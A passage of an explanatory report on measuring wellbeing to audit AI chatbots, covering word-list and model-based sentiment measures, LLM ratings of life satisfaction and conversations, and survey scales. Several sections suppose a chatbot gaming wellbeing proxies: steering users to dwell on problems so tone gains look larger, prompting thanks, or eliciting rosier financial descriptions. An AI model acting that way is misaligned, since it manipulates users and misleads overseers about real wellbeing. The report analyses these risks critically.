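| Hedonometer word list | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Sentence model (Swiss Chocolate, positive) | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Sentence model (World Well-Being Project) | 0.29 | 0.08 |
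| Person model | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Income and education alone predicted a county's life satisfaction with a correlation of 0.59, almost as well as the best language model. The supplement to Jaidka and colleagues shows that combining them with language raised the correlation only to 0.65. Language added more to predictions of feelings, raising the correlation from 0.35 to 0.52 for happiness and from 0.50 to 0.65 for sadness.

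The language model seems to detect prosperous, educated places, and tweets predicted a county's income and education at 0.85. The model could still be right about which counties are doing well, since money and schooling may improve people's lives. But it is a poor guide to the effects of a chatbot, which could make users lonelier without changing their income or education.

The correlations were also much lower for individuals. In a sample of 2,321 Facebook users who answered similar questions, no method had a correlation above about 0.26, and the correlation for LIWC's positive words was only 0.04. Averaging over a county removes much of the noise in what each person writes, but it also adds differences between places, such as wealth and dialect, that are weak evidence of how any one resident feels.

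### How "lol", "love" and "good" reversed the sign

Jaidka and colleagues traced much of the error to a few common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted. All three were more common in counties with lower wellbeing and lower incomes, and such words were especially frequent in the South and Southeast. People use "lol" to show amusement, but also to flirt, soften a remark or be sarcastic, and regions differ in how often they do so.

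This can reverse the ranking of two counties. Suppose that in every 1,000 words, people in a poorer county write the three words 15 times and other positive words 30 times. In a richer county, the figures are 8 and 33. The poorer county appears happier, with 45 positive words to 41, although its residents use fewer of the other positive words.

Removing the three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Its correlation with life satisfaction rose from −0.21 to −0.06, which is still too weak to be useful. Removing the same three words and twelve pronouns, such as "me" and "you", from the Hedonometer's list changed its correlation with life satisfaction from −0.27 to 0.01. The researchers needed the survey results to know which words to remove, and other words may distort the scores in another country or decade.

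Some negative words were misleading in the opposite way. Raters score "taxes" and "mortgage" as unpleasant, but people in affluent counties write them more often. A supervised model therefore learns to associate them with higher wellbeing, which improves its predictions even though using these words doesn't itself improve anyone's wellbeing.

### The defence of social media measures

Kjell and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Jaidka's, argue that better methods have answered most of the familiar objections. Analysts can give more weight to groups that are under-represented on Twitter, whose users are younger and more educated than the population. Counting by person limits the influence of automated accounts, which post a great deal. Supervised models still predict survey answers even though people present a flattering version of themselves online, so this cannot be distorting the estimates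 too badly. If the sample changes from month to month, researchers can follow the same users over time.

Weighting can correct for differences that analysts observe, such as age. It cannot correct for people who stop posting because they are depressed if others of the same age, sex, income and education keep posting. These personal details are also often guesses. Jaidka and colleagues inferred them from users' tweets, and their income estimates correlated with true income at only 0.41. Weighting changed their results little. For the model trained on counties, the correlation with life satisfaction fell from 0.62 to 0.59. Unrepresentative samples were apparently not the main problem in that comparison, and weighting did not separate wellbeing from wealth.

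Counting by person stops a prolific automated account from dominating the results, but each such account still counts as one person. Kjell and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 18% of Twitter accounts are automated. They suggest detecting and removing these accounts, but mention the concern that language models will make them harder to tell from people.

The argument about flattering self-presentation is sound up to a point. If everyone posted pure fiction, tweets could not predict telephone surveys in counties the model had never seen. However, a correlation across counties cannot be used to detect a bias that affects all counties equally. If every user became 10% more cheerful online without being any happier, the ranking of counties and the 0.62 correlation would stay the same, but the national average would rise. Someone auditing an AI system would mostly be concerned with nationwide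 changes like this.

Following the same users is the best of the proposals, because a change in who posts can't then be mistaken for a change in how people feel. It does not solve the problem of users who stop posting, or of changes in how the same users write. In 2023 Kjell and colleagues described it as a method for the near future, with early results mainly on opioid deaths. They also noted that the meanings of words drift and that models may need retraining every decade or so. Jaidka and colleagues found only a modest loss of accuracy over three years. A model trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted life satisfaction in 2015 and 2016 at .47, compared with .54 for a model trained on the later tweets.

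Google Flu Trends shows the risk of relying on such stability. It estimated flu cases from internet searches and could detect an outbreak up to a week before official reports, but in 2013 its estimates were nearly double the official figures. Kjell and colleagues blame its use of keywords, which could not distinguish people who had flu from people worried about it.

### Better models and worse access

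Language models have since replaced word lists in the largest projects. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (Iacus, Porro and colleagues, 2025) used specially trained models to classify about 2.6 billion US tweets from 2013 to 2023. The index covers health, purpose, virtue, relationships and financial stability as well as happiness. This answers the complaint that sentiment covers only a small part of wellbeing, but the index still depends on what people choose to post.

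Using a similar collection of posts, Iacus and Porro (2025), in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, found that posts from rural counties expressed more life satisfaction and posts from urban counties expressed more happiness. They attribute this to the difference between judging one's life and feeling good. That may be right, since the two can differ, but rural and urban Americans also write differently. The earlier problems with "love" and "lol" are a reason to check such a pattern against surveys before believing it. A model that correctly classifies "I did not enjoy the holiday" as negative avoids the Hedonometer's mistake, but its scores may still reflect regional habits of speech rather than differences in wellbeing.

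Both collections stop in 2022 or 2023. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, and the company ended free access to its data the following year. Kjell and colleagues had warned that high fees were the greatest risk to this research, and that the mix of users might change as some left in protest and others joined. Even before then, Twitter had changed how it processed posts without telling researchers, which caused sudden jumps in word frequencies unrelated to what people were writing.

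The loss of access affects outsiders most. A platform can still read everything its users post, and a chatbot company can analyse its users' messages, subject to privacy law. A regulator or university that wants to check their figures may have to pay for the data or accept what the company provides.

### When a platform can change what people write

All these results come from settings in which nobody was trying to raise the score. Facebook has shown that a social media platform can raise it by changing which posts people see. In January 2012 it ran an experiment on 689,003 users, which Kramer and two university researchers published in 2014. For one week, Facebook removed some of friends' positive posts from the news feeds of one group of users and some of friends' negative posts from those of another. For control groups, it removed posts at random. The researchers used LIWC again to count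 positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

Users who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per 1,000, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which the researchers could detect only because the sample was so large. They interpreted the result as emotional contagion, meaning moods spread from person to person.

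The experiment shows that the feed changed people's words, but not that it changed their moods, because nobody asked them how they felt. Users may have copied the tone around them, or felt that a complaint would be out of place among cheerful posts. Even if their moods changed a little for a week, nothing in the experiment suggests that their lives were going better. People who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind also wrote less overall, so the feed also affected how much each person contributed to the count.

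A platform that ranked posts to raise a sentiment score could show fewer posts about illness and grief. Other users would then write a little more cheerfully, and bereaved users, getting few replies, might stop posting about their loss. Both changes would raise the score, while the people who most needed their friends' support would get less of it. This is causal Goodhart, and a more accurate sentiment model would not prevent it, because the remaining posts really would be more cheerful.

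Autocomplete affects the words people write even more directly. In Dodds and colleagues' data, the average score was about 6.03 on Tuesdays and 6.06 on Saturdays. If a phone keyboard led people to write one extra "happy" for every 75 words that the Hedonometer counts, or roughly one in every 330 words they wrote, Tuesday's score would rise to Saturday's.

Posts written with AI have a similar effect. If a chatbot drafts one post in ten and its drafts score 0.3 points higher than the user's own writing, the average rises by 0.03, again the difference between Tuesday and Saturday. Following the same users would not reveal the error, since each user's posts really have become more positive. Analysts could try to detect and exclude AI-written text, but many people will edit the drafts or pick up their phrases and use them in their own writing.

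A score computed from messages to a chatbot has further problems. People often write to a chatbot because something has gone wrong, and a good chatbot may encourage them to describe the problem fully, which adds negative words to the transcript and lowers the score. A supervised model trained on county surveys could also reward a chatbot for getting users to talk about their mortgages, if people mention mortgages more in counties that report higher wellbeing.

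Developers could regularly retrain the sentiment model on new survey answers from the same users. This would correct some of these errors, because the retrained model would give less weight to words that the chatbot had made common. But the developers would have to keep surveying a representative group of users, including those who had left, and reading posts was supposed to avoid that expense.

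## Wellbeing as rated by language models

Researchers can ask a language model in plain words for almost any judgement, not only whether a text is positive or negative. They have used these models to predict people's life satisfaction from facts about them, to label the emotions in users' conversations with chatbots, and to interview large numbers of people. Each use needs its own checks, because a model that predicts survey answers well may still misread a conversation.

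### Predicting life satisfaction from a profile

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared six models' predictions of life satisfaction with the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The answers came from the World Values Survey, which asks about attitudes and living conditions. Powdthavee turned each person's answers into a written profile, with details such as age, country, occupation, income, recent hardship and trust in the police, but left out the questions about happiness and life satisfaction. In September 2026, each model received every profile and predicted the life satisfaction that person had reported, as a whole number from 1 to 10.

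| Source | Spread within income groups (SD) | Rise in life satisfaction per income step |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | 2.17 | 0.217 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.256 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.262 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.240 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.239 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.284 |

All six models correctly predicted that people higher on the survey's ten-step income scale would be more satisfied, though they slightly exaggerated the difference. They were much worse at predicting how much people's answers vary, and five of the six produced less than half the human spread. They still roughly matched the human pattern of more varied answers among poor people than among rich people.

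To find out why the models predicted a greater spread of life satisfaction among poor people, Powdthavee gave Claude Sonnet 5 2,000 profiles ten times each, changing only the stated income. Predicted life satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per income step, but the spread did not shrink steadily as income rose. Removing income from the profiles left the greater spread among poor people almost unchanged, and the same was broadly true of Gemini and DeepSeek. The pattern must therefore come from other details in the profiles, such as occupation or hardship. The experiment also shows that changing the stated income alone can change the predicted score, so a chatbot that got its users to describe their finances more favourably would raise their predicted life satisfaction even if they felt no better.

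### Why a narrow spread hides the worst-off

A narrow spread is what we should expect from a cautious guess. Two people with the same job, income and health may rate their lives 4 and 9, and a model that sees only their profiles does best to predict something in between for both. If predictions are well calibrated, so that people with a predicted 6 really do average 6, then

spread of predictions = r × spread of true answers

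where r is the correlation between the two. Claude's spread of 0.90 would fit a calibrated predictor with a correlation of 0.41. Powdthavee found that two ordinary statistical methods trained on the survey's own answers also gave too narrow a spread. Gemini's wider spread is not clearly better. It would require a correlation of 0.76, close to the ceiling of about 0.82 that noise in people's answers would allow if their reliability were .67, so some of the extra variation is probably error.

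Claude's predictions of life satisfaction vary less than people's own answers, so using them to count unhappy people can produce a large undercount. Suppose that average life satisfaction is 7 and that answers follow a bell curve. With the human spread, about 1 person in 19 would answer 3 or lower. With Claude's spread, it would be about 1 in 20,000. On a service with a million users, an audit based on the predictions would count about 50 such people instead of about 53,000. In Powdthavee's comparisons, the models' estimates of how many people were very dissatisfied were also often wrong, although the models broadly identified the income groups in which such people were most common.

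An analyst could stretch the predictions until their spread matched the human one. That would correct the total number of unhappy people without identifying them. With a correlation of 0.41, people whose stretched score was 3 would have given an average answer of about 5.3, and many people who had answered 3 would have stretched scores near the middle.

### Weaker predictions for poorer countries

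An earlier study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), tested four older models on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. The models' predictions differed from people's answers by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a standard regression trained on part of the survey. The errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower.

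The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for differences such as income and health, countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, even though each profile named the person's country. Accuracy was worse in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame training text that comes mostly from rich countries. For example, life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere.

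In another experiment, the researchers gave the models fabricated research papers about imaginary habits. One set linked hearing unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. Three of the four models then adjusted their predictions for habits that no paper had mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles, according to how closely the wording resembled that of the papers. Ratings of new technology could have the same problem, because few older surveys cover people who talk with an AI companion every day. A model may rate these people's lives by analogy with habits described in similar words.

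Supplying the missing facts helps somewhat. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its errors there shrank considerably but did not disappear. Its predictions for other regions also changed, so a developer who corrected one group's scores would have to recheck every other group's.

Language models do better at predicting what most people value. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans which life they would prefer in pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life and other respects. They estimate that the model chose the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. The model's choice also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A developer might use such a model to help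 decide which outcomes deserve most weight. But the participants were judging lives they had not lived, and Abdel Haq and colleagues do not claim that the model can identify an individual's preferences.

Predictions from profiles have the same weakness as the county models when used as feedback on an AI system. A chatbot could make users lonelier without changing anything in their profiles. To detect this, a rater needs information about what happened to the user, such as their conversations with the chatbot, which its operator already has.

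### Labelling emotion in conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built 25 classifiers to detect emotional cues in conversations. Each is a language model that answers a written question, such as whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name, with yes, no or unsure. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), five broad classifiers first check a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence on the model. If any of them answers yes, more specific classifiers look for signs such as the user seeking support or expressing affection. This saves computing, since most conversations contain little emotion. The researchers applied the classifiers to over 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them.

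Most of the heavy users in the study rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore miss a serious problem in a small group.

The length of a conversation can distort the results. One version of the method flags a whole conversation if the classifier flags a single message in it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations and about 40% of fifty-message ones. Heavy users could then look more emotional just because they write more. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

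Comparisons between features of a product can mislead too. Most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations on ChatGPT 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers randomly assigned who used voice in a trial, they found no clear sign that it made conversations more emotional. Apparently, people looking for an emotional conversation had been choosing voice, and an audit could easily have mistaken that for an effect of voice itself.

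Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined how users' tone changes during a conversation. It started from about 4.5 million conversations and identified 131,484 in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic or sexual roleplay. In the non-roleplay conversations with at least six user messages, a small Claude model rated the first three and last three user messages on a five-point scale from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began, though the most common result was no change.

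This is weak evidence that people felt better. A user might begin by writing that an argument with her sister has left her miserable, and end by asking Claude to shorten the apology it drafted. Her measured tone would rise from −0.5 to 0, although she might be just as miserable as before. Anthropic notes that people may state their problem first and discuss it in more neutral language later. Some would also have calmed down without the conversation, and the study had no comparison group to show how many. It also excluded people who gave up before their sixth message.

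Anthropic finds the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but some harmful conversations could score as positive on this scale. Anthropic instructed the rating model to ignore the subject and consider only the emotion expressed (*Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”*, 2025). The instructions include the example of someone who feels peace when thinking about death, which the model should rate as positive. This rule is sensible for measuring tone, but using it to measure wellbeing would give a good score to a person who may need urgent help.

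The appendix also reports that the ratings matched the standard labels for 92.4% of film reviews, 84.1% of examples from a second standard test and 67.6% of tweets. The tweets had three possible labels, and the highest known accuracy on them was 73.4%. The model can therefore recognise positive and negative language, but Anthropic did not compare its ratings with users' own reports of how they felt.

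### Checks against users' own reports

Phang and colleagues compared their classifiers with survey answers from about 400 users. Users who considered ChatGPT a friend more often triggered the broad classifiers and the ones for affection and seeking support. But the survey asked how people saw ChatGPT, not how their lives were going. In the randomised trial, participants who began lonelier showed more emotional signs in their conversations, but those who reported more emotional dependence or problematic use did not. Two of the broad classifiers are meant to detect emotional dependence and problematic use, so a developer should not treat low scores on them as proof that users don't have these problems.

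*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people to the donors' answers to a depression questionnaire. Among the donors, 195 had at least moderate symptoms. GPT-4o mini labelled 2.2% of this group's conversations as showing loneliness or isolation, compared with 0.8% of other donors' conversations. In a sample weighted towards health topics, it labelled 11.3% of the group's conversations as seeking support, compared with 5.3% of other donors'.

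The differences between the groups were clear, but little can be inferred from them about any one person. Sehgal and colleagues also trained a program to predict from language alone who had at least moderate symptoms. Given one person with such symptoms and one without, the best version would rank them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its usual setting, it would have flagged roughly 280 people, of whom 95 had such symptoms, and missed another 100 who also had them. The researchers consider this too inaccurate for screening.

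This may understate what a good rater could do. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, but the histories went back much further, and the best program relied on counts of word types. The language-model labels did not separate the groups much better, though. Support-seeking showed the largest difference, at 0.46 SD. If the scores followed bell curves, even that label would correctly rank a random pair, one from each group, only about 63% of the time.

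Some feelings may be especially hard to judge from a transcript. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, had five models rate conversations between a robot and 25 older Swedish adults, and compared the ratings with the adults' own reports. For enjoyment, the correlations ranged from .46 to .72. For comfort, which the survey measured by asking whether talking to the robot had felt strange, all five correlations were negative, from −.44 to −.67. The models tended to rate engaged people as comfortable, but someone can be fascinated by a conversation because it feels strange.

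With only 25 people, these figures are imprecise, and the .72 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .45 to .87. Still, the study shows that a consistent rater isn't necessarily accurate, and that repeating a question can make a wrong answer look more certain. When Lockwood and colleagues repeated the ratings, each model's ratings were largely consistent, and those of the two Claude models were almost perfectly so, including on comfort.

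The direction of the error depends on the task, so a fixed correction would not solve the problem. The five models overrated people's satisfaction, interest and comfort, but *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) found that a model's internal estimates of users' distress were too high compared with human labels. Lowering every estimate of wellbeing by the same amount might reduce the first error and increase the second.

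### Interviews with 80,508 people

A language model can also ask people about their lives directly. Anthropic built an automated interviewer, a version of Claude that asks set questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers. The company first tried it on 1,250 professionals, then in December 2025 invited everyone with a Claude account to take part. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries were interviewed in 70 languages. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports the results, which Claude also sorted into categories.

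The interviews are useful for identifying kinds of benefit and harm. One South Korean user had turned to Claude when a friendship became strained, because it seemed to understand, and said that this was how the friendship ended. A tone classifier might well have rated those conversations as warm and helpful. The interviews also show benefit and harm occurring together, which a single score would hide. About 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm, and people who valued the support were about three times as likely as usual to fear the dependence.

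The interviews cannot show whether AI made people's lives better overall. There was no earlier measurement and no comparison group, and the interviewer asked about participants' hopes before their worries. Although 81% of participants said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it, they were volunteers who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it. The sample therefore left out most people who had been disappointed and stopped.

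The interviews also measured attitudes to AI, which can differ greatly from life satisfaction. Claude classified 24% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa as negative about AI, compared with 36% in western Europe. The sub-Saharan share was the lowest of any region, although life satisfaction is typically lower there than in most of the world. Anthropic announced a follow-up study of how Claude affects people's wellbeing over time. That study would be more relevant, especially if it also followed people who stop using Claude and compared users with non-users.

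### What happens if a chatbot is trained on the ratings

A language model that scores conversations during training has the same role as the proxy reward models in experiments by Gao and colleagues. In those experiments, the proxy scores kept rising after true performance had begun to fall. Training on a language model's wellbeing ratings could similarly strengthen habits that raise the ratings without improving people's wellbeing.

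Anthropic's measure of changing tone would be easy to exploit if someone used it as feedback for an AI system. Suppose users usually begin a conversation at −0.2 and end at 0.1, a gain of 0.3. A chatbot that first encouraged them to dwell on the worst part of their problem might lower the starting score to −0.5. If they still ended at 0.1, the gain would double to 0.6 without anyone leaving happier. The chatbot could also raise the final score by saying goodbye in a way that prompts users to thank it.

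A language model that rates wellbeing may also share the chatbot's mistakes, particularly if both learned from similar text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) offers some evidence. The researchers asked 25 models to describe their own behaviour, then had people and language-model judges rate samples of the models' writing. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The judges' ratings correlated at .59 with people's.

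The researchers then asked whether a single underlying quality could explain all three correlations. Suppose that self-descriptions, judges' ratings and human ratings each reflect true responsiveness plus unrelated errors, and correlate with it at a, b and c. Self-descriptions and human ratings should then correlate at ac. The product of the other two correlations is ab × bc, or ab²c, which cannot exceed ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or .31, but it was .18. This suggests that the models and the judges share something that people's ratings do not reflect. With only 25 models, the gap could partly be chance, and the result does not show that similar training data caused it.

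Similar doubts apply when one model rates both sides of a conversation. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through a tool in which Claude answers their questions about each conversation. Early results from a group at Oxford show that users were more positive when Claude was warmer. Warmth may well please people, but Claude judged both the warmth and the positivity, so the same pattern could appear if Claude tends to read friendly exchanges as happy ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the results are sensitive to how researchers word their questions and that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

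Using several raters from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each rater's error has an SD of 1 and the errors correlate at 0.6. The average of five raters then has an error SD of √(0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 5), or 0.82, and no number of raters would bring it below 0.77. All five models in Lockwood's study rated comfort wrongly in the same direction, and all six in Powdthavee's understated the spread of life satisfaction, so agreement among models is a poor substitute for asking the people concerned.

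## Life-satisfaction surveys

Life-satisfaction surveys are a common check on automated measures of wellbeing. They can also provide direct feedback on an AI system if its operator is willing to survey users.

### Three ways of asking

The simplest instrument is a single question about satisfaction with life as a whole, answered from 0 to 10. The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, also runs from 0 to 10, but people imagine a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step is the worst, and say where they stand now. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answers to the ladder question. The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, consists of five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to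 7, and the ratings add up to between 5 and 35.

Asking more questions helps because a slip on one answer matters less. If k questions measure the same thing, each with reliability r, and their errors are unrelated,

reliability of the total = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If five questions each had the .67 reliability found for the single question, and their errors were unrelated, their total would have a reliability of .91. In practice the errors are partly related, since a good mood may raise all five answers. Diener and colleagues found a correlation of .82 between students' totals two months apart, though some students' lives will have changed in that time. The longer scale is most useful for following individuals, since averages over many people already remove most random error.

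### What the answers predict

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether people's satisfaction ratings predict what they do next. The test addresses a possible objection that satisfaction has no unit, so people who call their lives a 7 are making the number up. It used surveys that followed people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. Participants rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, and the researchers checked who had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the following year.

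People with lower ratings were more likely to take each of these actions in all three countries. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single rating predicted the action better than a set of facts about the person, including income, employment, education and number of children. The margins were often tiny. For separations in Australia, the model with the rating explained 19.3% of the variation, compared with 19.1% for the model with the facts. The rating's advantage was largest for job changes in the United Kingdom, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

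The made-up numbers are therefore informative. But people were rating particular parts of their lives, and someone who can judge a job accurately may find it harder to judge their life as a whole. The study therefore supports the life-satisfaction question only indirectly.

### Ladder and satisfaction questions rank countries differently

The ladder and the satisfaction question should rank countries similarly if they measure the same thing equally well. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the two questions in three international surveys. In the Gallup World Poll, which asked the same people both questions between 2007 and 2010, the two rankings correlated at .92. In the Global Flourishing Study, which covered 22 countries in 2023, they correlated at only about .6. Egypt ranked near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder, with averages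 2.7 points apart.

The wording alone cannot explain this, because rankings also differed when surveys used the same question. Life satisfaction in the Global Flourishing Study correlated at only .56 with life satisfaction in the World Values Survey. African countries averaged 1.8 points higher on the satisfaction question in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's. Rapid changes in people's lives are also an unlikely explanation, since Gallup's ladder averages are stable from year to year.

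Some individual answers are hard to interpret. Interviewers told people to keep the ladder in mind, yet Egyptians' most common satisfaction answer was 10, whatever step they had chosen on it, and 14% of them answered 5 to one question and 10 to the other. In Tanzania, among people who put themselves on the bottom step, nearly half as many rated their satisfaction 10 as rated it 0. Some respondents may be answering almost at random, or using only 0, 5 and 10.

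The two questions gave much more similar results about which circumstances go with a good life. The paper estimates how 15 characteristics, such as income, unemployment and marriage, relate to each question in each of the 22 countries. Strong disagreements were rare among the 330 pairs of estimates, even in Egypt. This is encouraging for measuring whether an AI system makes a difference, because an error that affects all Egyptians' answers equally cancels out when we compare Egyptians with each other. But a company should not compare its users' average with a national average from a different survey, because a gap of half a point could easily come from the questionnaire.

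### What an average assumes

We never directly observe a person's reporting function, the rule that turns their judgement into a number, so anyone who averages the answers has to make assumptions about it.

Comparing average life-satisfaction scores assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9. It also assumes that different people use the scale in the same way. Otherwise, a group could score higher just because its members choose higher numbers for the same level of satisfaction. The comparison also depends on each person using the scale in the same way over time, or a rise from 6 to 7 might only reflect a change in what they mean by 7.

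Random assignment solves part of this problem. If a company randomly assigns thousands of users to two versions of a chatbot, generous and strict raters will be about equally common in both groups. The comparison is still valid only if each step on the scale represents the same difference in satisfaction and the chatbot doesn't change how people use the scale.

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, suggests that people might share a scale without discussing it because they want the researcher to understand them, and so try to use the numbers as they expect others will. The obvious choice would be to treat 0 and 10 as the worst and best that lives get in practice, with equal steps in between. Plant notes that people skip questions about life satisfaction no more often than questions about their marital status, which would be odd if they found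 the numbers meaningless. This fits the hypothesis but does not show that people's scales match.

### Bond and Lang's objection

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that almost any comparison of average happiness can be reversed if the steps might be unequal. Suppose that half of group A answer 3 and half answer 8, while everyone in group B answers 5. Group A has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. Now suppose that true satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the answer, which makes the steps smaller towards the top:

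group A: (ln 3 + ln 8) ÷ 2 = (1.099 + 2.079) ÷ 2 = 1.589

group B: ln 5 = 1.609

Group B is now ahead, although nobody has changed their answer and a higher answer still means a better life. The order depends on whether the difference in quality of life between a 3 and a 5 is larger than the difference between a 5 and an 8, and we can't learn that from the answers.

This reversal is possible only because group A has more people at both the low end and the high end. If half of group A had answered 5 and half 8, no stretching of the scale could put group B ahead. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) turns this into a test. For each possible cut-off, the analyst compares the share of each group that answered at or below it. If the same group has the smaller share at every cut-off where they differ, it stays ahead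 under any relabelling that keeps the answers in order.

They apply the idea to a long-running American survey in which people call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". As national income grew between 1973 and 2006, the shares of both the very happy and the not too happy fell. If the steps between answers are assumed to be equal, average happiness fell slightly, but not significantly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even the most extreme rescaling could not produce a statistically significant rise.

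A chatbot could easily produce a result open to this objection. Suppose a new version moves three users from 7 to 8 and one user from 4 to 2. The average score goes up, but if each step between 2 and 4 is more than one and a half times as large as the step from 7 to 8, true average satisfaction has gone down. An operator should therefore look at the number of people giving low answers as well as the average score.

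### How uneven the steps are

How much the objection matters depends on how people actually use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, with gaps as large as they had in mind when they rated their own lives. The researchers score unevenness from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range:

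unevenness = SD of the gaps ÷ largest possible SD of the gaps

The average was 0.17. About 36% of those who passed the checks said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave similar or lower figures. One of them compared people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their heights in centimetres.

By this measure, the logarithm in the example is only a little more uneven than normal, at about 0.25 for a survey scale that runs from 1 to 10. Group B moves ahead at an unevenness of only about 0.05, when the steps between 3 and 5 are just over one and a half times as large as those between 5 and 8. An analyst who found two groups like these should therefore not say which was better off.

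Published findings are more robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur re-estimated over 40,000 results from more than 80 economics papers, including 28,522 on wellbeing from 73 papers. They could reverse the direction of about 60% of the wellbeing results if they allowed any rescaling that kept the answers in order. When they limited the rescaling to the unevenness that people typically show, they could reverse about 25%, most of which were already weak. Almost none of the findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level and central to a paper's conclusions changed direction. Results from natural experiments and randomised trials also held up better than those from other designs.

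Bond and Lang also worried that two people who both answer 5 may not be equally satisfied, and that such hidden differences could favour one group. Kaiser and Lepinteur found this problem to be minor, because measuring life satisfaction in whole numbers and on a continuous scale gave nearly identical results.

About 85% of findings that are only just statistically significant (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05) could lose significance with typical unevenness in the steps between answers. Small effects of a chatbot may well fall in that range. The relative size of effects is also uncertain. Kaiser and Lepinteur used ladder answers from 1.2 million Americans to calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. If the steps are equal, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. With typical unevenness, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000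 to $312,000. A developer can have some confidence in the direction of a clear effect, but much less in a calculation that weighs life satisfaction against money or one group's gain against another's loss.

### Correcting for how people use numbers

The last section assumed that people share one scale, even if its steps are uneven. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested whether they do. They gave 3,358 American online workers calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. The workers rated the lives of fictional people, as well as things unrelated to wellbeing, such as how dark a circle looked on a scale from 0 to 100.

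Take an invented case. The average respondent rates three circles 20, 50 and 80, and Maria rates the same circles 40, 55 and 70. Her answers fit a simple rule:

Maria's answer = 30 + 0.5 × average respondent's answer

If she also uses this rule for her life and rates her satisfaction 70, the average respondent in her position would have said 80. Benjamin and colleagues call the two numbers in the rule a shifter and a stretcher. They found that people who gave high ratings on the calibration questions also tended to rate their own lives highly, and that scale use differed between demographic groups. With only a few calibration questions per person, the correction is too noisy to apply to individuals, so they correct group averages and other group statistics.

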